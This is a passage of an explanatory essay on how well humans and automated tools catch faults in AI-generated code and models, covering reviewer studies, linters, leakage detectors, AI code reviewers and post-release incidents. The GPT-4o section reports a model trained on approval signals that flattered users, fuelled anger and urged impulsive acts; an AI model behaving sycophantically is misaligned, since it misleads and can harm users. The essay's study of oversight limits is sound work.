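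In 5 of the 35 cases where a participant produced a result that exposed the defect, the participant did not realise what it meant. In the other 30, the participant recognised the defect, and in 26 of these also fixed it. Participants fixed two further defects by other routes. An overseer who is paying attention can therefore still fail at any of several stages between a fault and its correction. Automation bias might explain why someone runs only a generic check, but it is a less natural explanation for why someone designs the right test and then misreads the result.

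Participants had little idea when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager will therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure, but might learn something by asking whether they checked more or less carefully than usual.

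Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of this difference must be time spent repairing code, so it doesn't prove that longer checking finds more defects. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) provides better evidence because its participants only had to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a program's result, without repairing anything. They spent an average of 123 seconds when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

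The 86 programmers in that experiment recognised 74 percent of correct assertions as correct but only 49 percent of wrong ones as wrong. In signal detection terms, this is a sensitivity of about 0.6, less than half that of a caseworker who catches 40 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion. For one function, which lists the items that two lists have in common, 92 percent recognised the correct assertion and 10 percent recognised the wrong one, which looked plausible but failed when an item appeared twice in the first list.

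### Skill and vigilance

Programming skill seems to help reviewers catch errors, although the evidence is mixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that any kind of experience they asked about, including years of programming, predicted accuracy.

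*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows the clearest effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones, who still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases.

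A visible failure makes people more careful only briefly, if at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the catch rate for silent defects fell sharply when even one correct output came between the visible failure and the defect, but only six people contributed to that result, and the researchers regard it as suggestive. Across the experiment, participants fixed 39 percent of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after one, so any lasting benefit was too small for this experiment to detect.

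Two-thirds of the agent's functions were defective, which is unrealistic and probably helped the programmers, since people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But the code wasn't for a real product, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Programmers might check code more carefully if their employer were going to use it to bill customers, although they would also have much more of it to read.

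### Explanations

An explanation of a model's answer could in principle let an overseer detect a systematic fault without counting errors. If the explanation shows that the model relied on something irrelevant, a single case might be enough. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, which the University of Michigan summarises in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

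In one trial, 457 hospital clinicians from 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0 percent of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions. Some of these explanations revealed the bias, for example by highlighting low bone density, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80.

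The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when clinicians saw the explanations. This was 2.3 points better than with the biased model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The explanations may have had no effect or may have undone more than half of the harm, but not all of it. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, far too few to establish a pattern by counting. The trial was therefore a reasonable test of whether an explanation can substitute for a larger sample, and it provided no clear evidence that one can.

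Specialists who build models have trouble with explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave each of 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes from 1994 census data, along with one of two common tools that graph how the model uses its inputs. The researchers had planted several flaws in the data. For one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless engineer might do with missing values. The graph therefore showed a sudden peak in predicted income at 38.

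Only 4 of the 11 found this suspicious, even though the researchers asked everyone about the relationship between age and income and counted any mention of confusion as a success. Like the five programmers who misread their own tests, one participant saw the evidence but accepted the peak, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants noticed the other three hidden flaws even less often. One person spotted that the same employer appeared under three different names, and three people spotted each of the other two. Overall, participants noticed the four flaws in 11 of 44 chances. When asked more broadly whether a model trained on 1994 data would suit the present, 10 of the 11 saw the problem. Their average confidence that they understood the graphs was 5.6 out of 7.

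Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw graphs with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important ones. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for release. About two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for release. Respondents with more experience of machine learning tended to be more cautious. The survey suggests that someone in the engineer's role at the hypothetical hospital can feel uneasy about a model without concluding that its release should wait.

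Some more recent studies are more encouraging about explanations in general. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases with or without advice from GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors.

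Their figures only weakly support that conclusion. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31 percent of the time with the plain version. The comparison is rough because the two versions were wrong on somewhat different cases. Still, the gain may have come mostly from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more readily, which would benefit patients but would not make radiologists better at noticing a faulty system.

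Two studies of image-based explanations found smaller gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with the AI's answer alone and 82.7 percent when it also gave explanations. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's answer and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant. These averages mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether explanations helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

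An incomplete explanation may be worse than none. Kaufman and Murali added plain-English comments to some of their assertions. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' judgements. Comments that omitted one of the assertion's conditions raised the programmers' confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, while their accuracy was, if anything, lower than without a comment (54 versus 63 percent). An overseer who reads a fluent but incomplete account of what a system does may feel that she has checked it.

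### Judging first, lists, training and feedback

Cognitive forcing is a popular remedy for automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it reduced overreliance on AI, although the most effective versions frustrated people. In the heart-sound experiment, it did not produce the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. In the last block, participants who judged first were right on 52 percent of sounds, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 27 points, which is too uncertain to conclude that judging first does harm.

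For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those asked about assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those asked about changed steps, but not significantly less often than those asked no questions.

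Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but their own robustness check undermines that recommendation. In that check, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who had considered assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the work correctly, compared with people who had answered no questions. Participants also rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, which is a reason not to choose an aid based on users' preferences.

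Another idea is to show several possible answers, so that the overseer has to choose between them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues saw a worse result with ranked lists of five possible diagnoses, which still show the reader which answer the model rated highest. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63 to 80 percent of the time, more than twice as often as with the plain version.

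Training in the weaknesses of AI does not reliably protect people either. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether they would have done even worse without it.

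Showing reviewers their own misses looks more promising. After the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their first solutions had fared, they recognised the silent defect in 54 percent of cases, up from 31 percent. They did extra checks no more often than before (in about 91 percent of cases in both rounds), but they interpreted the results better. One participant said that the unexpected failure "made me think there might be a trap in the questions".

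Every participant received the feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice. The improvement in fixing defects remained significant when the researchers accounted for which defects each person had seen. People became better at finding defects, but their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so they did not get much better at knowing when they had missed one.

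The researchers could give this feedback because they had planted the defects themselves. An employer could give such feedback only on faults it already knew about, either because it had planted them or because they had since come to light.

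## What linters and other automated code checks miss

An automated check compares a program with a description of right or wrong that somebody has to supply, so whoever writes the check has to know what to look for, just as an employer does when planting faults for reviewers to practise on. But a check doesn't get tired, unlike the programmers who missed silent defects, and it takes almost no effort to repeat, so it makes sense to automate as many checks as possible. How much they can cover depends on whether they examine the code alone, the code together with its data, or some account of what the program is for.

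### How a linter reads a program

A linter first parses the code, splitting the text into its grammatical parts and arranging them in a tree. For the line `rate = returns / patients`, the top of the tree is an assignment. One branch holds the name `rate`, and the other holds a division with `returns` and `patients` below it. If the text doesn't form a valid tree, the code contains a syntax error. Otherwise the linter checks each part of the tree against its rules. One common rule flags a variable that receives a value and then never appears again. Another flags a library that the program loads but doesn't use.

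The syntax tree for `rate = patients / returns` has the same shape as the tree for the correct formula, `rate = returns / patients`. Neither tree shows whether the number of patients is ever zero, which depends on the data; whether `returns` should count returns to other hospitals, which depends on the program's purpose; or whether next year's file will record returns in the same way, which depends on the conditions of use.

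Faults of this kind can be very simple. Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, describes a published speech-synthesis program that lets the user set a random seed, a number that should make the program split its data the same way every time. The program accepts the seed but never passes it to the random number generator, so a researcher who repeats an experiment with the same seed will get different results and no indication why.

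### A fault in one line

Meijer, Ohl and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Lost in the Woods?*, take an example from a real notebook, a type of file in which data scientists write and run code piece by piece. The notebook makes predictions from insurance data. A shortened version, with an age column added for illustration, looks like this:

```
1  train = pd.read_csv("train.csv")
2  encoder = LabelEncoder()
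3  train["Damage"] = encoder.fit_transform(train["Damage"])
4  model = RandomForestClassifier()
5  model.fit(train[["Damage", "Age"]], train["Response"])
6  new = pd.read_csv("validation.csv")
7  new["Damage"] = encoder.fit_transform(new["Damage"])
8  model.predict(new[["Damage", "Age"]])
```

Line 1 loads past cases. The column `Damage` contains "Yes" or "No", depending on whether the claimant's vehicle was damaged. The model needs numbers, so line 2 creates an encoder and line 3 applies it to the column. "Fit" lists the values in the column and assigns each a number, and "transform" replaces the words with those numbers, so "No" becomes 0 and "Yes" becomes 1. Lines 4 and 5 create and train a random forest, a model that takes a majority vote among many decision trees. Line 6 loads a second file to test the model on, line 7 encodes its `Damage` column, and line 8 makes the predictions.

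Line 7 should use `transform`, which would reuse the numbers from line 3. Instead, it uses `fit_transform`, which makes a new list from the second file. "Yes" can then be 1 in the training data and 0 in the validation data, so that the model treats damaged vehicles as undamaged. Python runs the code without an error because 0 is a valid number. An ordinary linter would not flag line 7 either, because the same command is correct in line 3.

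Meijer and colleagues write that the encoder numbers the values in order of appearance, but in scikit-learn, the library the notebook uses, it sorts them first. The numbers therefore change only if the second file contains a different set of values, which makes the fault harder to find. A validation file with thousands of claims will almost certainly contain both answers, so line 7 will produce the right numbers and the test score will be correct. If the insurer then releases the program and scores each claim as it arrives, the encoder will find a single value each time and give it the number 0. The model will then treat every damaged vehicle as undamaged.

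In this case, a check that reads the code could find a fault that testing would miss, but only if somebody has first specified that training data and new data need the same encoding.

### Code that is right for one file and wrong for another

Some faults are not in any single line of code. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) shows a five-line program that loads a file and trains a support vector machine on two of its columns. The version in this example classifies a new case by its distance from known cases, so the columns need roughly the same scale.

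Suppose the columns are age in years and income in euros. People aged 30 and 80 differ by 50, while people who earn 30,000 and 30,100 euros differ by 100. The model would treat the trivial difference in income as twice as large as the 50-year difference in age. But the same five lines are correct if somebody scaled the columns before saving the file. A linter that required a scaling step in every such program would raise a false alarm whenever the file was already scaled. Without that requirement, it would miss the error whenever the file was unscaled.

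### Checking the data, or following it through the code

An early alternative was to check the data instead of the code, as with the "data linter" that Hynes and colleagues proposed in 2017. Meijer, Sandahl and Varró describe this line of work as using subject knowledge to write test cases for properties of a dataset, such as its minimum or average. Such a test could catch a claimant with a birth date in 1875, or a column on an unusual scale.

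But a tool that reads only the data can't take into account which model will use them. Scaling the columns makes practically no difference to a random forest, because each tree only compares values with cut-offs. A warning about unscaled columns would therefore be useful for the support vector machine but a nuisance for the insurance notebook.

Another approach is to follow the data through the code without looking at the values. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) used it in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* to detect data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training. Leakage inflates test results before release, so people may release a model that does worse than they expected.

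The first example is a program that reports a pattern in random data. It generates 200 rows of random numbers with 10,000 columns, and a random yes-or-no answer for each row. It picks the 25 columns that best match the answers, and only then divides the rows into training and test data. Because the answers are random, the model should be right about 50 percent of the time, but the program reports 76 percent. Some of the 10,000 columns match the answers by chance, and the program chose its 25 using all the rows, including those it later used for the test.

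The tool finds such cases by tracing each variable back to the variables it came from. The researchers labelled functions in popular libraries by whether they treat each row separately, like replacing a missing value with zero, or combine several rows, like computing an average. The tool identifies training and test data by the commands that use them, and it reports a leak if the training data depend on a function that combined rows from the test data. It also reports test rows that appear in the training data, and programs that repeatedly use the same data to compare models without keeping any back for a final test.

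Yang and colleagues checked the tool against 100 random notebooks that they had labelled by hand. It could process 94 of them and reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real. It missed 19 others, so it caught 68 percent of the leaks. Six of the misses involved libraries that the tool did not support. Hand-checking was also difficult. The first person to label the notebooks got 7 of the 100 wrong, and the mistakes were found only when the tool's results differed from the labels and a second expert checked them.

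The tool then reported leakage in 29.6 percent of 107,603 notebooks from GitHub. Even among tutorials, which other people may copy, it reported leakage in 16.2 percent. Because the tool misses about a third of leaks, the true shares are probably higher. But many of these leaks may do little harm. Yang and colleagues note that processing training and test data together often has only a marginal effect when the two are very similar.

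They deliberately left out leaks that can be recognised only with information about what the data mean. In the hypothetical hospital, a column called `ward_2` might record the ward of a patient's second stay and be empty for everyone who did not return. A model that used it would score very well in tests but be useless on the day of discharge, when the column is empty for everyone. The code would handle `ward_2` like any other column. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) later brought leakage detection into a popular code editor and added suggested fixes, but it still covers mainly the same three types of leak.

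Tools can also monitor the data while a program runs. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes one that tracks individual records through a pipeline and measures how each step changes the make-up of the data. If a step dropped every patient without a street number, for example, the tool could show that most of the villagers had disappeared, but not that their returns to the smaller hospital were missing, because those records were never in the file. Grafberger also points out that earlier tools require people to know which errors to look for, and quotes a finding that teams often "discover serious issues only after deploying their systems in the real world".

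### Contracts between code and data

Meijer and colleagues' tool, dille, combines the two approaches. It reads the code without running it, but can also use statistics about the data. It first rewrites the program in a standard form, for example by splitting compound commands into separate lines and replacing calls to the programmer's own functions with the code inside those functions. It then draws a graph of the pipeline, with an arrow from each step to the next step that uses its output. The graph of the insurance notebook has one branch from the training file to `fit` in line 5, and another from the validation file to `predict` in line 8.

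The researchers also wrote 46 "contracts", each stating a condition for using a particular library function correctly. The contracts cover 11 kinds of fault that can affect random forests. When the tool reaches `predict`, it looks up the contract for that function, traces both branches back and compares them. Every `fit_transform` in the training branch must have a matching `transform` in the other branch. Line 7 breaks this rule, so the tool reports a fault whether or not the validation file contains both answers.

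Other contracts concern the data. One requires that no two columns are too strongly correlated. The tool takes the correlations from the original file and calculates how each step in the pipeline changes them. For example, dropping a column removes its correlations and leaves the rest unchanged. This doesn't require the individual records, which would help a hospital that can't share patient data. With only precomputed statistics, the tool found 591 of the 595 faults that it found with full access. Most analyses took less than a second.

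However, three-quarters of those 595 faults were missing random seeds, which make results hard to repeat but not necessarily wrong. Excluding missing seeds, the tool reported faults in 81 of the 451 notebooks that it analysed together with their data (18 percent), and in 573 of the 5,563 that it analysed without data (10 percent). The paper's abstract instead gives a range of 12 to 18 percent. All the notebooks came from Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, so the figures may not apply to pipelines at hospitals or insurers.

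The paper reports a precision of 91 percent, meaning that 91 percent of the faults the tool flagged were real. To measure this, the researchers sampled up to five flagged faults of each kind, 37 in total. The tool's designer and a machine learning expert who had not helped build it reviewed each one and discarded those they could not settle. They judged 29 of the remaining 31 to be real, which is 94 percent rather than the reported 91. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 98 percent.

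The average also hides that the tool was least reliable on unequal preprocessing, a structural fault. Only 60 percent of the sampled flags for it were correct, though the sample contained at most five of them. This weakness matters because the expert gave structural faults, such as the one in line 7, the highest score for relevance, 4.9 out of 5.

Precision does not measure how many faults a tool misses. Suppose 100 notebooks contain 50 faults, and a tool flags ten places, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 90 percent, but it has caught only 18 percent of the faults. To measure this catch rate, someone would have to find all the faults in a sample of notebooks by other means, as Yang and colleagues tried to do for leakage. Meijer and colleagues did not, so they treat their counts as a lower bound.

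Some indirect evidence suggests that such tools miss a lot. Meijer and colleagues also ran MLScent, an earlier tool with 76 detectors, on the notebooks. It reported 11,230 potential problems. Only six looked like possible matches for the faults dille found, and none of them turned out to match. When two tools for similar code find entirely different faults, each probably covers only a small part of what can go wrong. Samsonau estimates that existing tools cover 9 to 14 percent of the 66 fault patterns in *scicode-lint*. Several are also hard to use. One stopped working when the general linter it was built on changed, and another has not been maintained since its developer graduated.

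Even a tool that reads the data can check only the data it is given. In their smaller study, Meijer, Sandahl and Varró tried an earlier version of dille on 21 notebooks and found faults in five. Two of its warnings described a step for filling in missing values as unnecessary, because the sample of the data it had loaded contained none. The full dataset contained some, but they were rare. An engineer who followed this advice would have removed a necessary step and might have noticed the mistake only when the next incomplete record arrived.

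### What no property of the code reveals

These checks work because their rules apply to almost any pipeline. Training data and new data need the same encoding whether the program predicts insurance claims or heart attacks, so researchers can write the rule once and apply it to thousands of notebooks.

Automated checks can also cover project-specific rules if somebody states them. Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models*, had language models write and repeatedly revise pipelines for 68 prediction tasks. The instructions told the models, among other things, to combine at most three learning algorithms and to fit everything once, before making predictions. The researchers then ran automated detectors for violations on the 1,020 final programs and reviewed every flag by hand. Of the 24 flagged programs, 22 had broken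 a rule.

Thirteen of these had merely combined four algorithms, and five had built a forbidden form of internal testing. The other four refitted their preprocessing while making predictions, which is essentially the mistake in line 7. Each of those four had performed best on validation data among up to 100 candidates, so testing had not removed them. The 22 confirmed flags again measure precision, and Kitharidis and colleagues stress that the audit does not prove there are no other violations.

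A rule for what a program should predict is much harder to write. A "test oracle" is a source of correct answers for testing a program. Anyone can act as the oracle for a program that sorts names. But developers have a model learn its parameters from data because they can't write down the right ones themselves. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) point out in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* that no oracle exists for these parameters, which makes faults in the learning code hard to detect.

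Known answers for individual cases can partly check a program's output, but only if they answer the right question. Suppose two hospitals run the same program to predict which patients will return. One is on an island with no other hospital, so its admissions file contains every return. The other hospital's village patients go elsewhere when they fall ill again, so its file misses those returns. The program is right for the first hospital and wrong for the second. Someone who read all the code and data still couldn't tell which hospital was which, because the difference lies in where patients go when they fall ill. Similarly, a program that uses the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need may be wrong without containing a programming mistake.

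Automated checks become useful again once someone states the missing fact. If the engineer suspected that returns were missing, she could add a nightly check that the hospital's count agrees with a regional register to within 5 percent, but by then she would already have found most of the fault.

### Reviewers that can infer intent

A language model can use information that a linter ignores, such as variable names, comments and the request the program was written to fulfil. Samsonau's tool makes limited use of this ability. For each of its 66 patterns, it prompts a small language model with a specific question about the code, such as whether the program computed an average from data that included test cases.

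On notebooks from Yang and colleagues' study, the tool found every case of leakage caused by processing training and test data together, but about a third of its warnings were false. It found only 18 percent of the programs that reused their test data, and none of those in which test rows appeared in the training data. Its accuracy was 97.7 percent on examples written for its development. On research code not used in its development, another AI model judged only 54 percent of the tool's warnings correct.

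*Data Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a system that compares a data pipeline with the request behind it. The system writes the pipeline from plain English instructions, then translates it back into English. Suppose a manager asks for the average amount spent by customers whose food purchases came to more than $1,000 last month. If the translation leaves out the restriction to food, the system can detect the difference and correct the pipeline. It also writes several pipelines for the same request and favors those whose results agree, and it tests pipelines on small made-up datasets for which a language model has worked out the expected result.

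These checks can fail together if the language model misunderstands the request, because it may build the same misunderstanding into all the pipelines and the expected result. In one test of data analysis, the full system answered 94 percent of easy questions correctly but only 51 percent of hard ones. When Li and colleagues switched off all such feedback, accuracy dropped most noticeably on questions requiring long chains of reasoning, but this does not show how much the back-translation contributed.

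The request itself can also be wrong. If the hospital's manager had asked for a model that predicts "which patients will be readmitted here", a faithful translation of the code would match the request, and an automatic comparison would approve it. The translation might still help a human overseer notice the problem. The nurse would not understand the line of code that counts returns, but she might well object if she read "counts a patient as recovered unless she returns to this hospital".

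The best recent evidence on AI reviewers concerns general software, not machine learning pipelines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs. The best reviewer, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9 percent of cases and cost about $3 per change. A model released about five months earlier did so in 47.7 percent of cases, so the newest models may already do better than both. In a back-test at one AI company, a newer model found a bug that had already reached users.

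The reviewer did better on bugs that people had caught before accepting the change (79.6 percent) than on those they found only afterwards (64.2 percent). AI reviewers also found bugs more easily when the bugs were visible in the changed lines than when finding them required knowledge of the rest of the project. This seems to be one reason detection rates fell by up to 25.5 percent on a large company's private code, where only 23 percent of bugs were visible in the change itself, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects.

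The models that the researchers analysed opened the file with the bug in 96 percent of cases and commented on that file in 80 percent, but correctly identified the bug in only 56 percent. They seldom ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. A reviewer that can infer intent can therefore miss a bug by treating a statement of intent as evidence that the code fulfils it.

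Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues found that the strongest AI reviewers detected about a third of 584 known defects, and one commercial product detected 8.1 percent. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI reviewers raised about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised, although Yang, He and colleagues argue that human comments are a poor standard because they include trivial points and miss valid ones. The benchmarks use different bugs and different AI models, so it is hard to say which difference matters more.

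| Check | What it reads | Flags that were right | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage detector, 2022 | Code | 98% | 68% |
| Samsonau's tool, one type of leakage | Code, with a language model | 65% | 100% |
| Meijer and colleagues' tool | Code and, if available, statistics about the data | 94% | Not measured |
| Best AI reviewer of Yang, He and colleagues | Code, description and the rest of the project | Not measured | 72% |

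The figures in the table come from different programs and faults, so they are not a ranking. The last row also lacks a false alarm rate, because every change in that benchmark contained a known bug. The best reviewer made about six comments per change, all of which somebody would have to read. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier version of Pereira and colleagues' benchmark, describes a trade-off between missing important defects and giving programmers too many useless comments. Yang, He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert programmers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

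For silent faults, how researchers collect bugs is probably a bigger limitation. Half the bugs in Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark came from human reviewers' comments. The other half came from later reports, and the researchers dropped any report that did not describe faulty behaviour. A fault that nobody noticed can't be in the benchmark. The 72 percent catch rate therefore applies only to bugs that people found, and the rate for the rest could be much lower.

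An AI reviewer might still help with the villagers in the hospital example. Patients sometimes return to a different hospital, and a model with broad general knowledge could flag this when it reviews a line of code that counts returns to only one. None of these benchmarks measures how often AI reviewers flag such problems.

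## Four faults that AI companies reported after release

Before releasing a new version of an AI system, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, review code, run the version on large sets of test questions, ask staff to try it, and often give it to a small group of users. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the two companies published accounts of four cases in which faults passed such checks and reached users. The accounts include dates, causes and some figures, so outsiders can follow how each fault got through and how people eventually noticed it.

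### A model that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI noted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

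The fault came from the way OpenAI trains its models. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether people like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

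Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a made-up example, someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval counts for 12 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.81, but at 24 percent the flattering answer wins by 0.82 to 0.80. Two changes that each add 12 points to the weight of approval would look fine in separate tests, but training with both would teach the model to flatter.

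OpenAI tested the combined version with questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The results were generally good. But none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and the company's published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour.

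The A/B test was a poor way to find this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. The hypothetical hospital had a similar problem because its test file left out the same returns as its training file. A larger A/B test would probably have given stronger evidence that users liked the new version. A longer one might have done better, because OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

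Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who hold long conversations with each new version, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI trusted the figures instead, which it now describes as "the wrong call". The testers were right this time, but the company does not say how often they have felt the same about an update that turned out to be harmless. If they are often uneasy about harmless updates, their unease is much weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight.

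OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the figures look good.

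### Three server bugs that looked like one decline

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three bugs in the software that runs its models. It describes them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers were worse. A spot check can easily miss a fault this small, as the benefits office example showed. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers accidentally sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

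Even a small error rate can affect many people. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, someone who sends 44 unrelated requests has a 30 percent chance of having at least one misrouted. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. But the errors were unevenly spread, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted each other.

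On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips caused a second problem. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic identified the cause and reversed the change on 2 September. It then added an automatic test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The remaining bug was in the step that selects Claude's next word. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a probability. The program then keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to, say, 99 percent, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the leading candidates are "Paris" with 90 percent, "the" with 4, "located" with 3 and "Lyon" with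 2. The program will usually write "Paris". But if a bug removes "Paris" from the list, the other three share all the probability, and the chance of "Lyon" rises from 2 to 22 percent.

Anthropic's engineers had seen the most probable token disappear before, in December 2024, when they found that this sometimes happened on TPUs if the program was set to always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities with 16 bits each, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chips, made some steps use 32. At 16 bits, 0.4012 and 0.4008 both round to 0.4004, so two tokens with different probabilities at 32 bits can be tied at 16. Different steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable.

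In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a fix for the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, the kind of camouflaged failure that Bainbridge warned about. The shortcut saved time by tolerating small mistakes among the least probable tokens, but it returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model settings.

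The bug was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the outcome changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic reversed the change on its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It also replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

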